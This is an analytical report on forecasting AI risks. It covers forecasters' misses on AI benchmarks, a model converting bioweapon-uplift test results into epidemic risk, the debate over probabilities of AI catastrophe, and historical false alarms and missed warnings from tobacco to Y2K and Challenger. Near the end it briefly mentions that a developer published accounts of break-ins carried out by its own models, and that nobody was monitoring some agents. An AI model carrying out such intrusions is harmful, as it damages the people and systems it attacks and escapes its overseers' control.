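Taken together, the two biology surveys suggest that forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate what difference it makes. The evidence for the first half is good. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that have since been settled. Four of them concerned AI's results on tests:

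| What AI achieved | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat each as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Someone who answered 50% every time would have done better, scoring 0.25. The four results are not independent, since faster progress in AI would raise all of them, but the later panel and the biology survey erred in the same direction.

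The second half has much less support. Only the laboratory trial compared AI's measured effect on people with forecasts made in advance, and a single result would fall on the expected side half the time by chance. People who feared election deepfakes also overestimated their effect, but few gave numbers. Other evidence points the other way. Forecasters underestimated both AI revenue and the share of work done with AI's help, and they correctly predicted that the wider economy would not yet change much.

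Forecasters may underestimate progress in what software can do by itself and overestimate progress that depends on physical work. This narrower idea fits better, and the tournament offers some support for it from outside AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. However, a pattern that fits a handful of known results is easy to find. Repeating the laboratory trial with newer models would test this one properly.

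### Converting test results into a yearly risk

Developers regularly test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but a test score is not a risk. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, offers a way to convert one into the other. The report considers one kind of attack, in which an individual or a very small group releases an engineered virus that starts an epidemic. It breaks the risk into six quantities:

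- how many people have a given level of scientific training
- what share of them could make such a virus
- what share would be caught or stopped
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

No attack of this kind has ever caused an epidemic, so Righetti draws instead on past cases of bioterrorism, interviews, a survey, and figures for comparable events in other fields. A computer then runs the calculation many times, each time picking a value for each quantity from its plausible range, which gives a range of answers.

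Righetti next estimates what would change if a randomised trial found that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if AI also helped people produce attack plans that experts judge satisfactory. Without further safeguards, the number of people able to make such a virus and avoid being stopped would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The chance rises by a smaller factor than the number of capable people because most of the newcomers are not trained biologists, and Righetti assumes that they are far less likely to try.

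The ranges are very wide: 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and 0.15% to 13% after it. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave similar but slightly lower medians, 0.1% and 0.6%. Their agreement is weak support because they had seen the report's figures. The most doubtful estimate is probably the number of people who would try. If that estimate is ten times too high, the final risk estimate is too, and testing AI models cannot correct the error.

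The method is still useful because it shows which evidence would change the answer. Active Site's trial, for example, measured something close to the first threshold. Its published figures are consistent with a gain from AI of at most about 7 percentage points, so the models of mid-2025 apparently fell short of 10. The comparison is approximate because most participants were undergraduates and the tasks covered only part of making a virus. Yet o3, a model from that period, had met the condition that raised the experts' estimate to 1.5% in the survey, so a government that relied on the written test would have been considerably more worried than one that waited for the trial.

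### The dispute over probabilities of catastrophe

Estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity have even less evidence behind them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways, two of which are past cases and theory. Insurers use past cases to price car insurance, but AI has never caused human extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither animal extinctions nor the industrial revolution is similar enough to use instead. Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

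That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Few participants changed their minds, although they had spent months trying to persuade one another, with money as an incentive.

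Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments cannot use forecasters' records to judge their skill with very small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who also knows it but never gives less than 1%. The two differ on only about one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Reliably telling which is better from their Brier scores would take on the order of a trillion forecasts.

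This applies to an ordinary mix of questions, but a test that used only unlikely events would work much faster. If a forecaster kept giving a 1% chance to events whose true chance was one in a million, 300 independent questions would probably be enough to expose the mistake, by the rule of three. Finding 300 such questions would be hard. The greater difficulty is that someone who has proved accurate about earthquakes and coups may still know nothing about AI.

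*P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), from the podcast Doom Debates, is one of several replies to the essay. It accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian probability. This misses the point, because they accept in principle that one-time events can have probabilities and object only to governments relying on badly supported ones.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, makes a better case. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, points out that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers could take "negligible" to mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. Numbers also show what would change someone's mind. Hickman imagines a sceptic and a worrier who both say that an AI-assisted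 cyberattack on the power grid would increase their concern. If the sceptic thinks such an attack is 1% likely and the worrier 80%, the attack should move the sceptic much further. If both are consistent, it could raise the sceptic's estimate of the probability of extinction as much as a hundredfold, but the worrier's by no more than a quarter.

Hickman also cites forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while some commentators still predicted no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example is impressive, but forecasters could watch troop movements and draw on many earlier wars, so it does not answer the objection that extinction by AI has no precedent.

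A reader's comment under the original essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They had already argued in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That is a view about how governments should act under uncertainty, and it gives no reason to think the risk is low.

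Narayanan and Kapoor are right that figures such as 3% and 0.38% measure opinion and not a known danger. They suggested that anyone who did use these numbers should prefer the superforecasters', because forecasting skill usually beats expertise. But on the AI questions settled since then, the superforecasters did worse than the experts, although they did better on the laboratory trial. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought AI milestones were easier to forecast, but many of those forecasts turned out much too low.

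### From near questions to distant ones

The opinions of good short-term forecasters about extinction would deserve more weight if those forecasters also agreed about the distant future. The organisers of the 2022 tournament checked this by comparing each participant's accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest.

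This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Only some of the 38 questions concerned AI, so a forecaster could score well by being right about other subjects, such as hydrogen prices. The groups in the tournament also differed little in skill, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. More questions will be resolved in 2030.

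Hickman suggests giving less weight to claims that AI is all hype when they come from people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress. The tournament's two main groups fit this idea, since superforecasters gave lower chances than AI experts both to the progress that occurred and to extinction. But this is one comparison between groups that differ in many other ways. A more useful test would compare individuals, using only the AI questions.

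Someone who forecast AI progress perfectly could still misjudge the risk of extinction, which is roughly the chance that somebody builds a sufficiently powerful system multiplied by the chance that such a system then causes extinction. Suppose two people each gave a 20% chance that such a system would be built by 2040, and the rapid progress since 2025 has persuaded both to raise this to 60%. If one thinks such a system would have a 5% chance of causing extinction, their overall estimate should rise from 1% to 3%. If the other thinks the chance is 0.1%, their overall estimate should rise from 0.02% to 0.06%. Both estimates have tripled, but the first is still 50 times the second, and AI systems' test scores cannot show which is more accurate.

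## False alarms and missed warnings in earlier technologies

Nobody can yet check forecasts of an AI catastrophe, but many warnings about older technologies have had decades to come true or fail. If most of those had proved false, it would be reasonable to expect a new warning to be false unless the evidence for it suggested otherwise. Researchers' estimates of the share that were false alarms range from one in 20 to nearly all. The estimates differ mostly because researchers chose different cases and defined "false" differently.

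### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The low figure comes from Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The agency's first volume, in 2001, covered only missed warnings. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases in which someone claimed that regulators had overreacted.

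They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk, for instance with a ban or warning label, and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist. They used reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization where they could, then national reviews, then journal articles.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
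| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution that may create another risk | 6 | Banning nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

Besides the warning labels on saccharin, the false alarms were American limits on irradiating food, a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, and the swine flu campaign of 1976. That January, a new flu virus made twelve soldiers ill at a US Army base, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, so President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had the vaccine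 before officials stopped the campaign because a rare nerve disease was appearing more often among the vaccinated.

Hansen and Tickner still do not think the decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew. The far milder pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a repeat, spending $135 million on it was worthwhile as long as the chance of a repeat was above about 3.5%, leaving side effects aside.

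Hansen and Tickner started from accusations of overreaction, so their list leaves out warnings that nobody disputed. Four out of 88, about 5%, is therefore not the share of all warnings that prove false. They found that people who accuse regulators of overreacting are often wrong, or at least premature.

The figure also depends heavily on how we define a false alarm. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and frightened many parents, but it is not among the four because no government restricted the vaccine. If we count only the real risks and the four false alarms, 12.5% were false. Counting the 11 unregulated alarms as false too would raise the share to 35%, and also counting the 32 unsettled cases as false would raise it to 63%. The last two figures are extremes, since some of the added alarms may be sound.

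Hansen and his co-authors first published the 88 cases in 2007. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that they called some risks real when nobody had shown any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values. They also set a numerical threshold for calling an alarm false but none for calling a risk real, which makes false alarms harder to find. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they expect the number of false alarms to stay small.

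### Nearly all of them false

Wildavsky (1997), in *But Is It True?*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, went through the research behind dozens of health and environmental alarms with a group of students, none of them scientists. They found hardly any as serious as campaigners had claimed. Several of the same alarms appear among the 88 cases:

| Alarm | Wildavsky | Hansen and Tickner |
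|---|---|---|
| Acid rain | No significant danger except in a few places, such as some high-altitude forests | Real risk, because it harmed sensitive high-altitude forests |
| Asbestos in schools | No detectable danger to children | Real risk |
| Chemical waste at Love Canal, New York | No significant danger to residents | Real risk |
| Global warming | No credible evidence | Real risk |

The two sides largely agree on the facts about acid rain. Both accept that it damaged some mountain forests, but they disagree about whether that is enough to justify the warning. They also disagree about the burden of proof. Wildavsky wanted evidence that harm was probable before anyone regulated, whereas Hansen and Tickner want good evidence of safety before anyone calls a regulation mistaken. When the evidence is weak, Wildavsky therefore sees a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner see an open question.

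In "Balance in the Earth," his review of the book for The New Republic, the historian Alan Brinkley complained that Wildavsky's examples were selective and left out air and water pollution, whose dangers Brinkley considered irrefutable. Later evidence also strongly contradicts Wildavsky's position on global warming.

The sociologist Allan Mazur used a better sample. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a Resources review of his book, he took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher had listed by 1977, when the truth about many of them was still unclear. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42%) mistaken. With only 31 cases, the underlying rate of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 59%.

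Mazur also looked for early signs that distinguished valid warnings from false ones. Valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agency or a campaign group, and more often when few other scares were in the news. Heavy publicity did not indicate whether a warning was valid. But Mazur concedes that Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT, perhaps the most influential of all, had neither of the two signs of validity.

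### Tobacco

Some warnings concern harm that is already happening. In 1950, the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male patients who had other illnesses. Only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the other patients. On those figures, a smoker's odds of having lung cancer were about 14 times a non-smoker's.

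In January 1954, American cigarette makers answered findings that linked smoking to lung cancer with an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, which said there was no proof that smoking caused the disease. In 1969, an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote internally that "doubt is our product". The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964, 14 years after Doll and Hill's study, that smoking caused lung cancer in men.

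The industry also influenced what the scientific literature appeared to show. Barnes and Bero (1998), whom Hansen and Tickner cite, examined 106 review articles on second-hand smoke. Of the reviews whose authors had ties to tobacco companies, 94% concluded that the smoke was harmless, compared with 13% of the rest. Someone who counted all 106 without considering these ties would have found 37% calling the smoke harmless and concluded that experts were deeply divided.

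Hansen and Tickner suspect that similar campaigns explain some of the mistaken accusations in their list, which includes the claim that second-hand smoke does not cause lung cancer. But a company with money at stake can still be right. The evidence eventually supported the makers of saccharin, for example.

### The ozone layer

Scientists warned of ozone loss before anyone had measured it. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and break down the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

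Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs would destroy ozone, but the official estimates of the loss were far too low for the Antarctic. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the world's ozone. By 1984 it had lowered the figure to between 2% and 4%, and a sceptic could reasonably have said that the early warnings were exaggerated. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Almost nobody had expected a hole there, because the models had left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds.

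Later warnings could still be wrong. In early 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Northern Hemisphere. Reason's *Bad News Bearers* (1993) describes how they reported that April that no hole had appeared, and notes that few journalists covered the correction. In the spring of 2011, though, the Arctic lost so much ozone that some scientists called it a hole. The earlier warning was wrong about 1992, but a list of false alarms compiled in 1993 would have made an Arctic ozone hole seem less plausible than it was.

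Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out CFCs, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Wildavsky expected ozone loss to do little or no harm, and it has done little to most people, in large part because of limits on CFCs, which he also supported. Because chemists understand the reactions, they can estimate what would have happened without the limits. Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated CFC production growing by 3% a year and found that the world would have lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. This estimate is much better evidence for the precautions than the absence of disaster alone.

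### The year 2000 problem

No comparable simulation exists for the year 2000 computer problem (Y2K). Slate's *Was Y2K a waste?* found that no government or university had seriously investigated whether the money spent on the problem was worthwhile. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put the cost in the United States at about $100 billion and judged it justified, but did not compare costs and benefits.

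The faults were real. Martyn Thomas's *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) describes what companies found when they tested their systems. Chrysler set the clocks at one car plant to 31 December 1999, and the security system locked everyone in or out. The food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers and found date problems in about three of them, each of which could have stopped a production line. An aluminium plant was damaged at the end of 1996 because its software could not handle the 366th day of a leap year. Its sister plant was warned in time, switched to manual control and avoided damage. Thomas ran Y2K services for the consultancy Deloitte, so he had a professional stake, but the test results do not depend on his opinion.

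In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected the Y2K bug to make 2% to 3% of the chips built into machinery fail. Tests late in 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, according to the Senate committee, so the earlier estimate was at least 2,000 times too high. The lower figure came from testing the chips, so it cannot be a result of successful repairs, as the calm on New Year's Day could be.

The committee had also made a prediction that failed. In September 1999, it warned that breakdowns in countries such as China, Russia and Italy could disrupt supplies and even cause a mild downturn in the United States, as the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported. Italy is the most useful comparison because it was a rich country with many computers. Quiggin notes that its official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999 and that Italians repaired only critical systems,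 but Italy had no serious trouble.

Small firms did even less. Hoover (2000), in *Most small businesses win their Y2K gamble*, reports that about 1.5 million American small businesses made no preparations, and that most apparently had minor glitches at worst. But they are a poor guide to what would have happened at an unprepared bank, because a small shop typically runs standard software that its supplier can fix, while a bank may rely on millions of lines of its own code.

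The Senate committee offered several explanations for the calm abroad. Some countries made quick repairs in the last two months, turned their computers' clocks back, or ran equipment by hand. The committee added that many failures went unreported. These points support the claim that the bug was real, but they weaken the case for spending $100 billion, because they show how much people could do cheaply and late. Quiggin also cites surveys in which over 70% of companies had Y2K faults before January 1, 2000, and fixed almost all of them without the public noticing.

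Overall, the evidence suggests that repairing critical systems was sensible and that much of the remaining work could have waited until something broke. This was much harder to know in 1997 than in November 1999, when the chip test results were available and a year of early date changes had caused little disruption. The same prediction of widespread collapse was therefore a greater exaggeration in November 1999 than in 1997.

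### Why the base rate is fragile

The warnings people remember depend partly on what they want to prove. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows quotes the columnist George Will on the growing list of disasters "that were supposed to have happened, but haven't". She answers with a list of disasters that were not supposed to happen but did, including the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the chemical leak at Bhopal. Both lists are accurate, but neither shows how often warnings or reassurances prove wrong, because nobody has counted the ones that proved right.

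Whether people consider a warning a false alarm also depends on whom you ask and when. Shortly after New Year 2000, a CBS News poll found that 63% of Americans credited the lack of Y2K problems to the repair work, while 32% thought the problem had never been serious. Quiggin cites another survey from that year in which 63% of computer professionals and consumers called Y2K mostly hype. The evidence on mobile phones, one of the 32 unsettled cases, has become more reassuring since 2013. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer, even after ten years of use.

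Precautions distort the count further, because a warning that leads people to prevent the harm can later look like a false alarm. This is called the preparedness paradox. Suppose that 60 out of 100 warnings concern real dangers, and that precautions fully prevent 40 of those. A historian who counts a warning as correct only if harm followed will record 20 correct warnings and 80 false alarms, when the true numbers are 60 and 40. The error is largest where precautions work best, so a society that prevented most harms would appear to have faced few real dangers.

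### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like tobacco companies, AI companies control much of the evidence about harm from their products. They hold the records of what people tell chatbots and what agents do, and outsiders mostly see what the companies choose to release. But cigarette makers publicly denied the danger of smoking, whereas several heads of AI companies talk publicly about the dangers of AI, and Anthropic has published accounts of break-ins by its own models. A company can still speak freely about a future catastrophe while saying little about harm to its present customers.

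Whether people overreact or underreact to a risk also depends on who bears the consequences of a mistake. Quiggin argues that managers overspent on Y2K because they would have faced blame and lawsuits for a failure but no blame for waste. Hansen and Tickner describe the opposite pressure on health regulators, who expect affected industries to accuse them of hysteria. Many AI harms fall on people other than the developer, as tobacco's harms fell on people other than the manufacturer, so underreaction is more likely unless courts or laws make developers liable.

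Some harms from AI would take years to appear, as some harms from earlier technologies did. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking, and CFCs released before the 1987 Montreal Protocol are still destroying ozone. If years of relying on chatbots weakened people's skills, four years of mass use would be too short to show how much. Fake images and computer break-ins by AI agents do their damage within days, so a period with few such incidents is better evidence of safety.

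In other ways, earlier technologies are poor comparisons for AI. It makes sense to ask whether the warning about cigarettes was right because a cigarette has one main use, but AI has thousands, and the five AI warnings examined earlier had five different outcomes. Hansen and Tickner observe that a false alarm does less damage when people have an alternative, such as another sweetener in place of saccharin. General-purpose AI has no similar substitute, so restricting it by mistake could do much more damage.

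How fast a technology changes also affects how long evidence about it stays useful. A CFC molecule in 1985 was identical to one in 1974, so old measurements still applied while people argued. AI companies can release new models before a study of the old ones ends, so the findings, reassuring or alarming, may describe a product that few people still use.

Mazur's 31 cases suggest starting at roughly even odds for an ordinary claim, such as that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and then relying on the specific evidence. His signs of a valid warning would favour a published experiment over a campaign group's statement, and would count somewhat against any warning made in autumn 2026, when AI was constantly in the news. However, Mazur found these signs by looking back over a few dozen cases, and nobody has tested them on AI.

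The record gives no usable starting figure for judging claims that AI could cause human extinction. The 88 cases and Wildavsky's examples are mostly about pollution, food and medicine, and even a repeat of the 1918 flu would have left most people alive. A list of past extinction warnings would not help much either, because those dangers had other causes and AI could be more or less dangerous than any of them.

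## How people and institutions learn from harm they have lived through

Most people judge a danger by what has happened to them, their neighbours or their organisation, rather than by studying historical cases. Living through a disaster often makes people prepare better for the next one, at least for a while, but a long quiet spell or a lucky escape can make them prepare less well. Most of the research concerns gambles, floods, epidemics and spacecraft, so it applies to AI only by analogy. The main exception is a set of experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now.

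### Being told the odds and finding them out

Parents who look up a common childhood vaccine can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after it. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has about a 93% chance of never having seen one. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, use this example to suggest why doctors and parents disagree about vaccines even when they agree on the facts.

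In a test of the idea, 100 students in Israel each faced three of six gambling problems. Half the students read the possible results and their odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click showed them one result drawn at random from the gamble behind that button. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

In one problem, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had learned by clicking. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. The differences were all consistent with people giving rare events too little weight when they learn from experience, and too much when someone tells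 them the odds. Psychologists call this the *description-experience gap*.

Part of the explanation is that the students clicked each button only about seven times, and seven draws have a 48% chance of missing a 10% event. In the problem above, 12 of the 25 students who clicked saw the large loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 gambled. Of the other 13, seven (54%) took the certain loss, close to the 64% among students who read the odds. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that most of the gap in this problem came from which outcomes the students happened to see.

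Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that unlucky samples, in which the rare event seldom or never appears, only partly explain why people underweight it. Hertwig and colleagues had also found that the later half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half, which suggests that people give recent results more weight. Showing people the full record should help if they are complacent because they have never seen the rare event, but if they give too much weight to recent experience, they may stay complacent even when they know the figures.

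The gap could affect how people judge chatbots. Someone who has asked 500 questions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous answer, has a 61% chance of never having received one. That person may trust the chatbot too much, while someone who has only read about its errors may trust it too little. This is a guess based on students playing for small sums. The students could see every result, but a chatbot's user may receive a dangerous answer and not recognise it.

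### Flood insurance after a flood

Ordinary home insurance in the United States does not cover floods, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy from a federal programme. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2014) used these purchases to measure how people's beliefs about floods change. They are suitable for this because a flood does not raise the premiums of the homes it damages, and anyone can look up the local risk on a public map.

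In the year of a large flood, affected communities had 8% more flood insurance policies per person than the year before. The increase peaked at 9% the following year, so a town with 100 policies before the flood would have had about 109. The increase then shrank, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from zero. When another flood hit the same community, the pattern repeated.

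One flood should not change people's estimate of flood risk much in a place with decades of records. Suppose a town has had eight floods in 50 years. A flood the next year raises the estimated yearly chance from 16% to about 18%. A resident who remembers only the last five years, all dry, would raise their estimate from zero to one in six, or 17%. Gallagher found that the rise and fall in flood insurance purchases fit the behavior expected of people who had forgotten earlier floods or never known about them, and did not fit that of people who used the full record.

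It is unclear whether purchases fell back more often because people forgot or because newcomers had not lived through the flood. Purchases fell back faster in growing communities, which have more newcomers. But if newcomers explained the pattern, counties where many people move in should have responded more strongly to a flood, and they did not. An organisation can also lose what it learned from its last accident when people forget or when those who dealt with it leave.

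News coverage had some of the same effect as experience. Communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one bought about a third as much extra insurance as the flooded communities did. They responded just as strongly when their own flood history was quite different from the flooded community's, so viewers apparently did not consider whether the flood was relevant to their own risk. Most people also learn about AI accidents from the news, and may not ask whether the system involved resembles the one they use.

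Economists generally think that too few Americans have flood insurance. For many households, the temporary jump in coverage after a flood may therefore be a move towards the right level rather than an overreaction, and the mistake is to cancel the policy later. Some may still be buying too much, because premiums are 30% to 40% higher than the expected damage. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance* (2014) found the same brief increase in Georgia between 1978 and 2010, but its data come from the same federal programme, so its support is only partly independent.

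Gallagher could treat forgetting as a mistake because he assumed that each community's flood risk stayed constant. With AI, it often makes sense to give old evidence less weight, because companies keep replacing the systems that produced it. The difficulty is discarding outdated evidence, such as a retired model's error rate, without also forgetting findings that still apply, such as the discovery that nobody was monitoring the agents.

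### SARS and the response to COVID-19

Governments may retain the lessons of a disaster for longer than homeowners do. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003, is caused by a virus closely related to the one that causes COVID-19. *Combating the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ru, Yang and Zou, 2021) examined whether places that had gone through SARS reacted faster to the new disease 17 years later.

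Ru and colleagues first compared Google searches in 178 countries and territories, excluding mainland China, between 20 and 31 January 2020, when most of these places had no COVID-19 cases. Google rates interest in a search term from 0 to 100, and the average for "coronavirus" was about 9. After adjusting for population, wealth, continent, trade with China and early cases, they found that places with SARS cases in 2003 scored about 13 points higher than places without.

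Researchers studied how quickly 142 governments imposed six kinds of Covid-19 restriction. Each doubling of confirmed cases made a government about 1.5 times as likely to close all schools on a given day in countries without SARS deaths, and about 2.5 times as likely in countries with them. The pattern was the same for the other five restrictions and for countries outside Asia.

The evidence that SARS caused the difference is much weaker than these figures suggest. Only ten of the 178 places had SARS deaths, and most of the ten are in Asia, so the check outside Asia depends on very few cases. Those ten may also differ from the rest in ways that Ru and colleagues did not measure. *HIV policy legacies, pandemic preparedness and policy effort to address COVID-19*, a similar study of countries' experience with HIV, lists several possibilities, including the type of government, the strength of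 the civil service and the leaders' ideology. A country with a capable civil service might respond quickly to an epidemic whether or not it had been through SARS.

Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether living through SARS helped governments respond to COVID-19. According to *Effective COVID-19 Control*, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Vietnam and Singapore acted fastest among the Asian governments it compared, and SARS had hit all four. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* describes how China took about five months to mount a nationwide response to SARS, but imposed large-scale measures within two months of the start of COVID-19. Sources disagree about Canada. Ru and colleagues cite a Canadian expert who said that SARS had greatly helped the country's response, whereas *An exploration of the political, social, economic and cultural factors* calls the response relatively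 slow despite SARS.

The same review gives an example of people learning the wrong lesson. SARS, a near miss for most of the West, had stayed mostly in Asia and then died out, so many Western governments assumed that the new virus would do the same. They had seen strict measures elsewhere contain a dangerous virus, and concluded that such viruses do not reach them.

### Lucky escapes

Safety engineers use near misses to estimate how often to expect disasters, but the people involved often feel reassured by them. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that this is because people judge a near miss by its outcome and therefore count it as a success. In the paper's first study, students and NASA staff rated a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful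 one, although the lucky manager had made the same decisions as the one who failed.

In a second set of studies, participants ran a simulated Mars rover whose wheels could be damaged, and were paid according to how well they did. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on past failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose riskier actions. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and found that the near misses had lowered the felt risk.

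Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable. If a pump fails and the backup works, engineers have learned that the pump is less reliable than they thought and that the backup may be more reliable. The mistake is to take in only the good news. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, but became more careful if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

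### The O-rings on the space shuttle

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is the best-documented case of an organisation making this mistake. Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in sections, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between sections. Hot gas was never supposed to touch the O-rings. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. Engineers at NASA objected to the design, and a memo in January 1978 warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure".

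On the space shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, found that nobody mentioned this at NASA's top-level review before the next flight. As more flights came back with damaged rings, NASA and its booster contractor, Thiokol, increased the amount of damage they called acceptable and did not ground the shuttle. On 28 January 1986, a joint in one of Challenger's boosters failed soon after launch, and all seven astronauts died.

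Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, wrote an appendix to its report called *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. In it he describes how officials justified flying after an earlier launch had burned a ring to a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so they claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compares this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge still stands, but it has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. Nobody understood why some flights burned the rings more than others, so nobody could be confident that the next burn would not be three times as deep.

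NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of the 24 earlier flights all succeeding was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. Those successes were therefore only weak evidence for the managers' estimate. Other evidence strongly favoured the engineers. Feynman notes that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, about 1 in 25, and thought that even great care would not reduce the rate to 1 in 1,000. Shuttles eventually flew 135 times and two were lost, about 1 in 68 flights.

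The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 followed the same pattern as the loss of Challenger. Foam had regularly struck shuttles during launch without destroying one, until a piece made a hole in Columbia's wing. NASA had redesigned the booster joints after Challenger, but it had not learned to treat other kinds of unexpected damage as warnings.

Near misses can also mislead people who take them seriously but look at nothing else. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident published two graphs of O-ring damage against temperature. The graph of only the damaged flights shows no clear trend, because some of the damage occurred in warm weather. Adding the undamaged flights makes the danger of Challenger's cold-weather launch obvious, because nearly all of those flights took place in warm weather.

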